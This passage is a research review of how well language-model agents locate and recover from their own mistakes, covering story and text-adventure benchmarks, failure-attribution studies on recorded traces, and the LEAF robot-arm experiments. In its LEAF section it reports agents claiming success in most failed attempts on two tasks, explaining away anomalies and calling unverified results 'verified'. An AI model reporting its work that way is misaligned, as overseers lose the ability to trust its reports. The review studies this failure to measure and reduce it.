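The unaided completions may not show good diagnosis either. At the choice point that was hardest for them, Claude averaged six wrong picks and GPT-4o seven. A model that had traced the failure to a two-way choice should make only one wrong pick there before switching to the other option. Trial and error could explain some of the extra attempts, as could choices that work only in combination.

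GPT-4o had the lowest first-try accuracy of any model in Self Recovery mode but completed the most runs in its batch. Doubao had the highest first-try accuracy and never finished a run without help. The sample is too small to show that first-try accuracy and recovery are unrelated, but there is no sign that models with more accurate first picks recover better.

### How far back the models went

Wan and Ma found that most models typically went back only one or two steps, even when the failure came from a much earlier choice or from several choices together. The theory section covers the drawbacks of undoing the latest choice first when the mistake lies further back.

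This finding comes from a discussion of failed runs, not a measured distance, but it is consistent with the counts from the completed runs. Doubao made 89 picks at 59 choice points, so 30 were repeat picks, spread over 21 retries. If each retry was one return to an earlier point, Doubao repeated about 1.4 choices per return and DeepSeek-R1 repeated about 2.0. These estimates are rough because a new pick can lead to a part of the story where every choice is new, which adds no repeats.

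A short return is often right, because many bad endings in a branching story presumably follow soon after the mistake, and going back one step then fixes it in a single attempt. That would fit the mistakes that the models resolved at once. Distinguishing sensible short returns from shallow search would require knowing how many choices separated each bad ending from its decisive error, and how the recovery rate changed with that distance. It should be possible to calculate both from StoryBench's graph, but the published measures do not include them.

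Shallow search alone doesn't explain why a model would pick the same wrong option nine times. One possible reason comes from *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that call tools. When a failed call stays in the context, the model can copy it, and 29% of runs under an ordinary harness ended in a loop of repeated calls. Deleting the failure and starting afresh raised this to 67%, because the goal and the earlier steps that had produced the wrong call were still there and led the model to it again. Likewise, if a wrong option in a story looked right given the scenes before it, it will look right again when the model rereads them, unless the model gives weight to the ending it has just seen.

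In that study, blocking the repeated call stopped the loops but did not solve the task. Revealing an answer in StoryBench similarly removes an obstacle without showing whether the model could have found the mistake.

### Recall and reasoning in the same score

A model could fail one of StoryBench's hard choices because it has forgotten something from a distant scene, or because it remembers the scene and draws the wrong conclusion. Wan and Ma describe these choices as involving multi-step reasoning, delayed consequences, or facts about the situation that the player has to track. The paper treats hard accuracy as a measure of reasoning, but a low score does not show whether memory or reasoning failed. First-try accuracy, which the paper treats as a measure of retention, also depends on reasoning, since a model with a perfect memory could still misjudge how the teacher will interpret silence.

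A few choice points where a model gets stuck can also greatly lower its hard accuracy. In Doubao's first completed run, 25 of 60 picks at hard choice points were wrong, and 18 of those 25 came from the two points where it never found the answer. (Both must have been hard, since it made only two wrong picks at easy points in the whole run.) Without those 18 picks, its hard accuracy would be 83% rather than 58%.

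Two weak pieces of evidence suggest that forgetting was not the main difficulty. Wan and Ma report that models sometimes contradicted earlier events even when the relevant facts were in the prompt. Doubao's first-try accuracy was also 83% both in its completed run with limited input and in its run without the limit, although the limited run used about a twelfth as many tokens. A later section covers experiments designed to separate the two abilities.

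These results all come from one game. Wan and Ma acknowledge that a single text-based story may not represent other kinds of task, and that six chapters may be too short to test very distant consequences. Because the game is published, a model may also have seen descriptions of its plot in training, which would raise first-try accuracy without any reasoning about the story.

### Later games and newer models

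No one appears to have published a replication of StoryBench on models from 2026. Several later tests use games to examine parts of the same ability, and some give the agent more to do.

In Self Recovery, the model can tell from the bad ending that something has gone wrong. Text adventures often give no such signal. A player can use up an object needed for a later puzzle and keep playing for hours after the game has become unwinnable. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 text adventures that Infocom released in the 1980s, and saved the state after every step. The agent could return to any earlier step by typing a restore command with the step's number. It was not told when to do so or how far back to go, so it had to notice the problem as well as find the cause.

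Agents made more progress with the restore command, and stronger models gained more from it. After 500 steps, the difference in progress between runs with and without the command was more than 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 6% for the smaller Grok 3 Mini. These gains show that agents could use rollback effectively, but not that they returned to the decisive error. An agent would also gain by restoring the previous step each time its character died, or by using saved points to try every option in turn.

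The agents' main difficulty in these games may have been the puzzles. GPT-5, the best model tested, passed 37.8% of the checkpoints on average without hints and 70.0% with the games' official hint booklets. No model finished any of the 25 games without the booklets. A low score can therefore mean that the agent could not solve a puzzle, whereas in StoryBench the right option is always on the screen.

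Phan and colleagues also found that agents misremembered their own actions as the history grew. In *Zork I*, models were wrong about which room they had dropped an object in. In *Wishbringer*, most struggled to get back down a cliff they had climbed, though they only had to reverse directions still in the context. An agent that misremembers its actions will have trouble finding where it went wrong.

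In *EMemBench*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of memory directly. An agent plays a game, then a program writes questions about that run and computes the answers from the game's records. In text games, GPT-5.1 scored 76.7% on questions about a single fact but 35.7% on those that required linking several steps. In a visual survival game, it scored 23.5% on a group of logical questions that includes one type asking what caused the agent's death. A correct answer to that type would name the immediate cause, such as an attack or starvation, not the earlier decision that left the character exposed. Li and colleagues call StoryBench one of the closest settings to their own and point out that it relies on a single game written in advance.

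Other tests have a model replay the same game to see whether it learns from its earlier mistakes. *Playing With AI* (2026) found that models playing *Zork* kept repeating failed actions and did not learn from mistakes across sessions. They completed about 10% of the game on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 20%. Epoch AI, a research group, had later models play part of the campaign game *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over the playthroughs, and all stayed far below an expert human's 20 points out of 21.

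These two results come from a task that is harder than Self Recovery in one respect, because the model must carry a lesson into a new game. They also cannot show whether the models failed to find their mistakes or found them but did not act on them.

Newer models may play such games better. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reports that this model was the first to solve a ten-room puzzle game built as a personal benchmark. The model could have succeeded just by making better decisions the first time, so the result does not establish that models have become better at revising. StoryBench's figures describe models that are now one to two years old and should not serve as an estimate of what current models can do.

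*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a later story test, has a model narrate a story and checks whether it keeps established facts straight while a player tries to upset the plot. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, avoided contradictions through 20 turns in only 42% of stories. The test doesn't address recovery, since the narrator never has to find the cause of a failure, but it shows that a model newer than StoryBench lost track of stories fairly quickly.

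*BenchTrace* (2026) separately tests whether a model can locate the source of a failure. The model reads the full record and final score of a 110-step text adventure and names up to three stretches where better play would have helped most. It then classifies each error, for example as overlooking an important object or making an illogical decision. The model does not have to play on from the point it names, so a plausible diagnosis does not show that acting on it would improve the result.

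## Reading recorded failures: can models name the step that went wrong?

In StoryBench, a model has to find its wrong choice and then make a better one. Studies of failure attribution test only whether a model can find the error. The model reads the trace of a failed run, usually produced by other models, and gives the step number of the decisive error, which researchers can check against a human label.

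### The Who&When benchmark

Most of these studies use Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains traces of 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer questions that call for web searches, file reading or calculation. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, and these "generated" traces have at most ten steps. The other 58 traces, labeled "hand-crafted", come from a single team that people designed, and they average 29 steps. Experts identified the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, and they sometimes disagreed.

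Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking a model which agent made the decisive error and at which step. With the all-at-once method, the model receives the whole trace and names both. With the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be the decisive error. With binary search, it picks the half of the trace that it thinks contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

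Small error rates compound in the last two methods. If a step-by-step reader wrongly flags a correct step 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of the first 20 correct steps. It also has to judge each step before seeing what the step led to. Binary search needs five judgments for a trace of 32 steps, and a reader that gets each one right 85% of the time finds the faulty step only 44% of the time.

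The best method in 2025 named the right agent in 53.5% of traces but the right step in only 14.2%. Random guessing would find the step in 19.1% of generated traces and 4.2% of hand-crafted ones, so the models of that time did little better than chance. *AgenTracer* (2026), which labels failures automatically by changing a step and running the system again, also describes reasoning models as generally scoring below 10%, but that is true mainly of the longer, hand-crafted traces. In figures that *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reproduces from the same research, DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.9% on hand-crafted traces and 29.5% on generated ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18.9% and 38.8%.

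### Tracing an error through the steps

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe a Who&When trace in which an agent made a wrong click at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and spent the following steps on recovery attempts that also went wrong. They call this problem downstream contamination. A model that judges each step on its own tends to blame one of the later steps, where the trouble is more visible.

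Dependency-guided methods try to avoid this by working out which steps used the results of which others. *DeFA* starts with links that follow from how agents communicate, such as between a tool request and its result. A model then adds links based on content, such as between a calculation and the step that supplied its numbers. Next, *DeFA* marks steps that may have violated the task's requirements and traces where each problem came from and what it affected. Finally, it considers which correction would have turned the failure into a success.

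In one trace, a web-browsing agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the number of films in common as five, when the correct number was six. DeFA links these steps as 12 → 16 → 19. The table from step 12 correctly placed *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but the agent at step 16 counted *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead. The data from step 12 was correct and step 19 only repeated the wrong count, so DeFA identified step 16 as the error, which matches the human label.

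With GLM-5.2, DeFA named the exact step that went wrong in 52.7% of all Who&When traces, compared with 17.9% when the model read the whole trace at once. Hiding the links that showed how errors spread, while keeping the same candidate steps and evidence, lowered DeFA's accuracy to 40.2%. In both versions, the correct step was among the candidates in 83.2% of traces. The full method therefore failed more often by choosing the wrong candidate (about 30% of traces) than by leaving the correct step off its list (about 17%).

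Before looking at the steps, FALAT's model works out from the task and the wrong final answer how the work should have gone, to avoid accepting an agent's flawed but coherent reasoning as the standard. It then labels the kind of link between pairs of suspicious steps. If a step merely builds on an earlier error, the model blames the earlier step. If a later step corrected the error, or nothing later used the result, it drops the candidate. The model examines up to three remaining candidates more closely and compares its choice with the neighboring steps.

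Rafi and colleagues report that FALAT's best configurations found the exact step that went wrong in 46.0% of generated traces and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. In a test with GPT-5.4-Mini, removing the link types lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 37.3% on generated traces and from 22.2% to 18.8% on hand-crafted ones. The second drop is about two of 58 traces, so it is weak evidence. As in DeFA, a model judges whether a correction would have worked, and nobody reruns the task.

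### Is the responsible step represented inside the model?

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues take the links from inside the reading model instead of asking for them. As a language model processes a step, its attention weights indicate how much it draws on each earlier one. The method first gives every step an error score, based on how weakly its internal representation matches patterns found in a collection of failed traces. It then passes the scores backward:

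final score = own score + γ × weighted average of the later steps' scores

The weights come from attention, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much the later steps count. A step that looks harmless rises in the ranking if later steps that score badly drew heavily on it. The collection of failed traces doesn't need labels for the responsible steps, but the researchers use a smaller labeled set to tune the method. With Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, the method found the responsible step in 47.6% of generated traces and 34.5% of hand-crafted ones.

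A model might also represent the responsible step internally and still name the wrong one. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. On generated traces, Qwen 7B named the right step in 14.3% of cases with the best prompt, while a probe on the same model found it in 47.6%. On hand-crafted traces, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. The paper calls this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

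To try to close the gap, the researchers then identified attention heads, components of the model, that tended to focus on the responsible step. They fed the step these heads focused on most into the heads that produce the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2% on generated traces and 10.7% on hand-crafted ones.

The evidence is too weak to say that a model "knows" which step went wrong. Unlike the prompted models, the probes learned from labeled examples, which may explain part of the gap. For instance, a probe could have learned where errors usually occur in these traces, and the paper does not compare it with guesses based on position alone. All seven models in the probe experiments also had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

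*ReCast* measured how distinct the responsible step is from the others in a model's internal representations. On its scale, values near 0 mean that responsible steps overlap with the others, and 1 means that they are cleanly separated. The best untrained representations scored 0.03 on generated traces and 0.17 on hand-crafted ones. Training an additional network to separate the steps raised these scores to 0.29 and 0.59, and the method named the exact step in 45.4% of generated traces and 33.3% of hand-crafted ones. The two studies are compatible, because a trained classifier can use a faint signal even when a step closely resembles its neighbors overall. The activations do seem to contain some information about the responsible step, but methods designed to extract it still miss the exact step more than half the time.

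### How far accuracy has come

The best results of autumn 2026 are well above those of 2025, though each study used a somewhat different selection of Who&When traces.

| Exact step on Who&When | Generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess, Zhang and colleagues | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, all at once, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| FALAT, best model for each set, Rafi and colleagues | 46.0% | 29.1% |
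| *ReCast* | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Attention-based method, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt, Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompt, Zheng and colleagues | 46.0% | 39.3% |

DeFA reports a single figure for both sets combined, the 52.7% given above. GPT-5.6 Terra's results, combined in the same way, come to about 47% without any special method, and the difference is within sampling error. Dependency links clearly help a given model, but a stronger model with a plain prompt does about as well as a weaker one with links. The percentages in the last two rows are consistent with test sets of only 63 generated and 28 hand-crafted traces. Opus 4.8's 39.3% would then be 11 correct answers out of 28, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 58%. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so newer models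 may have seen it in training.

Finding the step that went wrong is still difficult in long traces. DeFA identified the exact step in 45.8% of traces with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. A random guess in the longer group would be right at most 3% of the time, but an agent that relied on DeFA's diagnosis would still usually go back to the wrong step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists attribution over long traces as an open problem.

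Accuracy is much higher when researchers plant the error. On traces from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark with injected errors, DeFA reached 80.3%. Even the all-at-once prompt reached 69.7% with the same model that had scored 17.9% on Who&When. Some of the difference arises because the step is easier to guess on Who&When Pro, where ReCast's random baseline scored 25.7%, compared with about 13% on Who&When. An injected error may also stand out from the text around it, and its location is known for certain.

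Scores from different papers are hard to compare. ReCast reports 21% to 33% for the all-at-once prompt on Who&When Pro, while DeFA reports 68% to 72% for the text traces in its tests. The papers used different models and samples of traces, but the gap seems very large for the same basic method.

### Near misses

Many studies also count an answer as correct if it falls within a few steps of the label. On Who&When, DeFA was far ahead of the all-at-once prompt on exact steps, but when answers within three steps counted, DeFA scored 71.7% and the prompt 68.5%. The prompt may have found the right part of the trace but not the exact step. However, a margin of three steps either way covers seven steps, so in a ten-step trace, always answering "step 5" would be counted as correct for any error from step 2 to step 8.

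Scoring with a margin of error is more informative when traces are long. FALAT's best score on hand-crafted traces was 29.1% for naming the exact step, 40.0% for coming within three steps, and 53.4% for coming within five. An answer within five steps can help a person debugging the system, because reading the named step and the five on either side takes much less time than reading a hundred.

For an agent that has to go back, it also matters whether the step it names is too early or too late. The decisive error in the Lisbon trace is the hotel booking at step 2. An agent that went back to the hotel search at step 1 would do a little extra work but would reconsider the booking. If it went back only to the airport car at step 3, it would leave the booking in place. Scoring that accepts any answer within one step of the error treats both as correct. Downstream contamination makes the problem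 worse because it pushes answers toward later steps.

### Natural mistakes in long runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces Traverse, a benchmark built from 1,423 traces in which errors arose naturally. The agents were fixing software, working in a computer terminal or analyzing biological data. Without knowing whether the run failed, a model reads the trace and has to decide whether it contains a mistake and, if so, name the first one.

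The labelers counted a decision as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and took the agent off every path that could still solve the task. This differs from the definition of a decisive error. Suppose the Lisbon agent had found plenty of flights for June 10 before booking the hotel, and the flights had then sold out. Choosing a refundable room would still have saved the €300, but the labelers might reasonably find no mistake in the booking.

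Two people labeled each trace independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two scored 0.77 for agreement on whether a trace contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much more than the experts in the study by In and colleagues, perhaps because Traverse has a stricter definition. However, about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied had no single turning point, and the location test leaves such runs out.

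The table shows results on failed runs for three of the six models they tested.

| | Software: flagged as faulty | Software: exact step | Software: within 3 | Terminal: flagged as faulty | Terminal: exact step | Terminal: within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 26.8% | 45.8% | 97.0% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 21.9% | 48.7% | 97.8% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 7.2% | 17.3% | 92.2% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

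No model found the exact step in more than a third of the software or terminal runs. Disagreement among the human labelers can't explain most of these misses, because the labelers agreed with one another far more often than that. Software traces averaged 28 steps, and a random guess in a trace of that length would be right about 4% of the time, so the models did use evidence from the traces.

Claude's 7.2% on software shows why noticing a failure and locating the faulty step need separate scores. Claude flagged fewer than a third of the failed software runs, and each one it didn't flag counted as a miss. Among the runs it flagged, it found the exact step 23% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Gemini. GPT-5.5 flagged more failures but was also more prone to false alarms. About two in five of the software runs it called faulty were fine.

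On the biological tasks, which averaged only ten steps, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 63.2% of failed runs. The short length probably explains some of that result, and the different kind of work may too, but there were only 38 failed runs. A 4-billion-parameter model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labeled traces located mistakes better than all six models, which were much larger. That suggests that locating mistakes depends on training for that task as well as general ability.

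### Where the error was and what it was

*BenchTrace* also asks models to explain an error after locating it. Its 1,821 episodes cover text adventures, household tasks, web shopping, group travel planning and other tasks. Two AI models labeled each episode, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the errors that mattered most. The benchmark scores localization and diagnosis separately, and gives the model the correct stretch of steps for diagnosis. It also tests detection by asking whether the agent could have done better at all.

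BenchTrace scores the location a model gives by dividing the number of steps it shares with the label by the number of steps in either one. If the label is steps 10 to 19 and the model answers 15 to 24, they share 5 steps out of 15, for a score of 33%. This method suits errors such as wandering in circles, which have no single faulty step.

| | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: correct answers | 94.9% | 94.1% |
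| Localization: average overlap of the model's answers | 46.0% | 56.9% |
| Diagnosis: correct type of error | 45.1% | 55.8% |

Both models passed all three parts in fewer than 30% of episodes. The high detection scores may be weak evidence of skill, because a model that always reported room for improvement would score well if most episodes contained errors. In group travel planning, GPT-4.1 answered the detection question correctly only 66% of the time.

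Travel planning also shows that a model can locate an error without correctly classifying it. The episodes were short, averaging 6.5 steps, and the error locations GPT-4.1 gave overlapped with the labels by 95%. Given the correct location, however, it identified the type of error only 37% of the time. In follow-up tests of whether agents avoided a similar failure later, only a fully correct reflection was strongly associated with success. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may score higher.

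### How reading a trace differs from recovering

In all of these tests except Traverse and BenchTrace's detection question, the model is told from the start that something went wrong. An agent working on a task often doesn't have that information, and the software results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much accuracy can drop when a model has to detect the failure itself.

The reader also sees the whole run, including everything that followed the error. An agent sees only what has happened so far, and its harness may have shortened or removed the early steps. But the agent can reopen a file, repeat a search or check a booking, whereas the reader has to decide from the text alone.

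The model reading a recorded failure usually did not make the error either. It may lack information that the agent had, but it is seeing the decision for the first time, whereas models in StoryBench often repeated their own wrong choices. As a precaution, FALAT has the reader form expectations before reading the steps. This would be harder for an agent, because its earlier reasoning is already in its context.

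Finally, the reader does not repair the failure it diagnoses. DeFA's diagnoses did help agents with later tasks. When used to improve written instructions for spreadsheet tasks, they raised accuracy on new tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points more than the usual analysis of failures did. But the original failures were not fixed. Likewise, correctly naming step 2 of the Lisbon trace would not change any of the bookings.

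## Experiments that vary what the agent is told about its failure

An agent that doesn't recover may have missed the problem, blamed the wrong decision or failed to carry out the repair. Researchers can separate these possibilities by restarting the agent from the same failure several times and telling it a little more each time. In the Lisbon example, they could tell one copy of the agent only that the trip has failed. A second copy would also learn that the flight lands a day after the hotel booking begins, a third that it should have checked flights before paying for the room, and a fourth would also receive a working repair. If success rises sharply when one of these hints is added, the agent probably lacked the information in it.

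A second attempt can succeed by luck, so researchers have to compare retries that include each hint with retries that don't. A hint may also give the agent more than one kind of help. For example, telling the agent that the hotel booking was the mistake locates the error and also narrows down what to change.

The belief that models can fix errors but not find them comes from an early experiment of this kind. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Gladys Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2, a Google model, solve puzzles step by step, and they labeled the first wrong step in each solution. GPT-4, the best of five models at finding that step, was right 52.9% of the time. To test correction, the researchers cut each solution off just before the wrong step, had PaLM 2 write a different step there, and let it finish. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the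 type of puzzle. Restarting from a randomly chosen step fixed 5% to 22%.

Knowing the location of the mistake helped PaLM 2 on every type of puzzle, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The model received no explanation of the mistake and only made the decision again at that point. Nothing outside the text had changed in the meantime.

### LEAF: robot tasks with hidden traps

Xie and colleagues published LEAF, the most detailed experiment of this type so far, in November 2026. It consists of 40 tasks for a simulated robot arm, with three versions of each. Every task contains a trap that the instructions don't mention, such as a nearly invisible lid on a box, a card with a weight hidden in one end, or an empty carton among full ones that look the same. The agent looks at camera images and moves the arm through a tool. It isn't told whether it has succeeded until it declares the task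 finished or uses up its budget.

The researchers checked every version with two scripts. One was written with knowledge of the trap and completed the task, and the other followed the obvious strategy and failed. Agents had up to three attempts and kept their history from one attempt to the next. On 34 of the tasks, the scene returned to its starting state after a failed attempt. On the other six, the agent had to continue from the state in which it had left the scene.

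LEAF sorts each model's 120 runs by when the agent recovered, if it did.

| Number of runs | Clean success | Error repaired within the first attempt | Success on a later attempt | Failure on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 52 | 44 | 16 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 6 | 51 | 33 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 39 | 42 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 28 | 33 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 9 | 20 | 91 |
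| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 9 | 15 | 96 |

These figures allow a fairer comparison of recovery if we exclude the clean runs, which had nothing to repair. In the remaining runs, GPT-6 Astra repaired its errors within the first attempt 46% of the time, Opus 5.5 38% and Sonnet 5.5 24%. Opus made errors in fewer runs than Astra but repaired them in a smaller share of those runs.

First-attempt success depended heavily on the kind of trap. The two leading agents succeeded on the first attempt in 67% to 100% of cases when the trap was a misaligned gripper, a disturbed object or a blocked grasp. Their success rates were only 20% when an object had a deceptive shape and 33% when it had deceptive weight or friction.

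### What happened when agents learned the cause

For the main experiment, Xie and colleagues chose eight tasks with deceptive shapes or physics and collected each model's own failed first attempts. They then reset the scene and gave a fresh agent the record of the failed attempt and one more try. They told every agent that the attempt had failed. Some agents also received a measurement of the error, such as the object's distance from its target. Others received the measurement and the hidden cause, and the rest received both plus a repair that had worked in simulation. The researchers ran the experiment twice.

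| What the agent learned | Opus 5.5 (15 failures) | GPT-6 Astra (14 failures) | Sonnet 5.5 (18 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Also the measured error | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| Also a working repair | 83% | 86% | 58% |

Opus had the clearest result. When told the cause of its failure, it recovered in 14 of 15 cases in both rounds, but without the cause it never recovered in more than 8. It could evidently carry out the repair but had not diagnosed the failure. The result for GPT-6 Astra was less clear. Telling it the measured error raised its recovery rate as much as then telling it the cause did, and giving it a ready-made repair raised the rate further.

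Opus did slightly worse when given the repair than when given only the cause, a difference of three runs out of 30. Xie and colleagues suggest that agents followed the prescribed movements too rigidly and stopped adjusting to what they saw, but a difference this small could also be chance.

In one task, Opus had to put two blue cubes into a box with a transparent lid. On its first attempt, it left them on the lid and reported success. A fresh agent told only of this failure lowered a cube, but the arm stopped about 2 cm too high. The agent attributed this to the front wall of the box, moved the cube slightly inward and tried again, with the same result. Another fresh agent was given the diagnosis that cubes released over the box would stop on a lid. It lowered the empty gripper to find the lid's height, pushed the lid off and put both cubes inside.

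When agents weren't told the cause, they tended to repeat the choice that had failed. None of the four models removed the lid in 36 attempts at this task. After the weighted card tipped off a shelf, Astra and Opus slid the same end out first in 10 of 11 retries. When the two companies' models missed the cause, they blamed a slip of the arm in 51% of attempts and adjusted speed, force or distance. In another 33%, they treated the odd result as a normal part of the scene. StoryBench's models also repeatedly picked the same wrong options, but those models were much older, and LEAF's agents could see physical evidence that their choice had failed.

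Poor diagnosis was only part of Sonnet's problem. Telling it the cause of a failure more than doubled its recovery rate, but it still failed in 39% of retries. Its first grasp held the object only 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus. Astra's first grasp held only 40% of the time, but Astra made up for this by repairing its own slips within an attempt twice as often as Opus did.

The experiment is somewhat biased toward diagnosis as the explanation, because its tasks were chosen so that a hidden cause makes the obvious strategy fail. Revealing the cause would presumably matter less on tasks without this feature. Revealing some causes also nearly gives away the repair. For example, an agent that is told there is a lid on the box has little left to work out.

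### Undone steps and anomalies explained away

In that experiment, the researchers told every agent that it had failed. LEAF's ordinary runs show how agents behave when they have to notice the failure themselves.

Thirteen tasks record when an agent undoes work it has already completed, for example by knocking a block off its mark while closing a lid. This happened in 36% of Opus's attempts and about half of those by Astra and Sonnet. Agents restored everything they had undone in only 10% to 32% of the affected attempts. In the logs, once an agent had checked off a part of its plan, it moved on to the remaining objects and seldom looked at the finished ones again, which may explain the low rate. The Lisbon agent would make the same kind of mistake if it changed the flight and never looked at the airport car.

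In other cases the agent noticed a problem but dismissed it. On two tasks with subtle traps, agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of these false claims by Astra and Opus, the agent had noticed an anomaly and explained it as normal. For instance, Opus detected that the arm had stopped early over the transparent lid, concluded that the cube had reached the bottom of the box, and later described the cubes as verified.

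Instructing Opus to verify every goal before finishing raised its success rate from 0% to only 13%, whereas telling it the cause of its failure raised the rate to 88%. Looking at the transparent lid again doesn't help much if the agent still believes the same thing about it, because the agent needs to suspect the lid and touch it.

### What agents learned from their own history

Retries that kept their history did better than memory-free retries for the other models as well as for GPT-6 Astra, which the first section covered. History raised the three-attempt success rate by 21.6 percentage points for Opus, 12.7 for Sonnet and 10.8 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Across paired runs on tasks with a single trap, agents solved 20% of cases only with history and 1% only without it, a difference too large to be due to chance.

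Xie and colleagues then removed parts of the history to see which ones Opus had used. They took 57 cases in which Opus had failed on its first attempt and let it try up to two more times.

| What the retrying agent could see | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Full history | 36 of 57 (63%) |
| Images, robot readings and verdicts, without its own commands or reasoning | 29 of 57 (51%) |
| Images and verdicts only | 22 of 57 (39%) |
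| Nothing from earlier attempts | 14 of 57 (25%) |

Of the 22 extra recoveries that full history made possible, 15 also occurred when the agent had only the observations, so the evidence from the failed attempt seems to account for most of the gain. The agent's own commands and reasoning may have added something, but the paper does not report that difference as statistically significant. Including them did no visible harm on balance, although an agent's earlier answers can also hold it back, as the next section discusses.

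General advice also helped. The researchers wrote a short set of rules based on their findings, called LEAF-Lite, which tells the agent to test an assumption before acting on it, recheck finished parts, and change at least one named choice after a failure. With these rules, GPT-6.1-Sol's success within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, and its rate of restoring undone steps rose from 25% to 60%. But the researchers tested the rules on the tasks whose failures had inspired them, so the gain might be smaller on other tasks.

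### When the cause is an earlier decision

LEAF is a limited test of self-recovery because the hidden cause of a failure is usually a fact about the world, such as a lid or a weight, rather than a choice the agent made many steps earlier. An agent can discover the lid without searching its own history for the decision responsible or working out what else depended on that decision. In the experiment with hints, the reset also removed the consequences of the agent's failure.

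The desktop study by Hu and colleagues comes closer, because the mistakes were in applications that the agent had used earlier. Without hints, six models recovered from 102 of 2,250 failed states. Recoveries rose to 145 when the models were told that an error existed, and to 226 when they were told where it was.

Even when given the location, the models failed to recover from 90% of the states. Most of the states (83%) came from open-weight models that completed only 5% to 18% of tasks from a clean start, and such models have little chance of finishing a task from a damaged state, however good the hint.

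In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) planted faulty rules in the written instructions that the agent, a small model called Qwen3-4B, followed when answering questions. One rule required rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten, which lowered the model's arithmetic accuracy from 80% to 27%. Another required writing counts in words, which lowered its counting score from 90% to 0% because the grader expected digits. The same model then saw one failed question with the correct answer, wrote a diagnosis and revised the instructions.

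The revisions responded to the evidence. In 61% of cases they fixed the question that the model had seen, compared with 24% for its other failures. But the model never called a rule wrong in its 18 diagnoses of failures caused by the planted rules. In five of the six diagnoses for rounding, it said that the agent had applied the rule when it should not have. The revised instructions restricted when the rule applied, which was enough to repair the failure.

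All 12 revisions kept the rule about number words, and two stated it more firmly. In six cases, the model claimed that the agent had broken the rule, although the agent had followed it by answering "five" where the grader wanted "5". The model treated the instructions as correct and looked for the fault in how the agent had carried them out. The first prompt had asked the model to preserve the format rules for final answers, which might explain this, but when a new prompt allowed it to change them, only 1 of 11 revisions fixed the problem.

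Another experiment kept the target question fixed and varied which failure the model saw. Qwen3-4B repaired the target 20 percentage points more often after seeing the failure on that question than after seeing a similar failure. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant.

He also looked for the same effect in the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code after a failure. Of 145 modifications, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance. In that system, a separate model turns each failure into a general proposal, and the agent that edits the code never sees the failure, so the proposal may have left out the specific lesson. Both sets of results come from older or very small models, so they don't show how a current frontier model would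 treat a bad rule of its own.

### Failures with and without an error message

Kraishan varied how a failure appeared to the agent, but not how much the agent learned afterward. The study used 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform. In each faulty run, one tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter under its old name, or returned a believable but false value.

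Models treated each of the three faults with explicit errors as a problem in 91% to 92% of runs, even though each fault required a different response. The figure for false values was only 58.8%, as noted in the first section. The presence of an error message evidently mattered more than what had gone wrong. A judge model classified the runs from what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it would count as having missed it. The judge agreed with a human on 86% of a sample.

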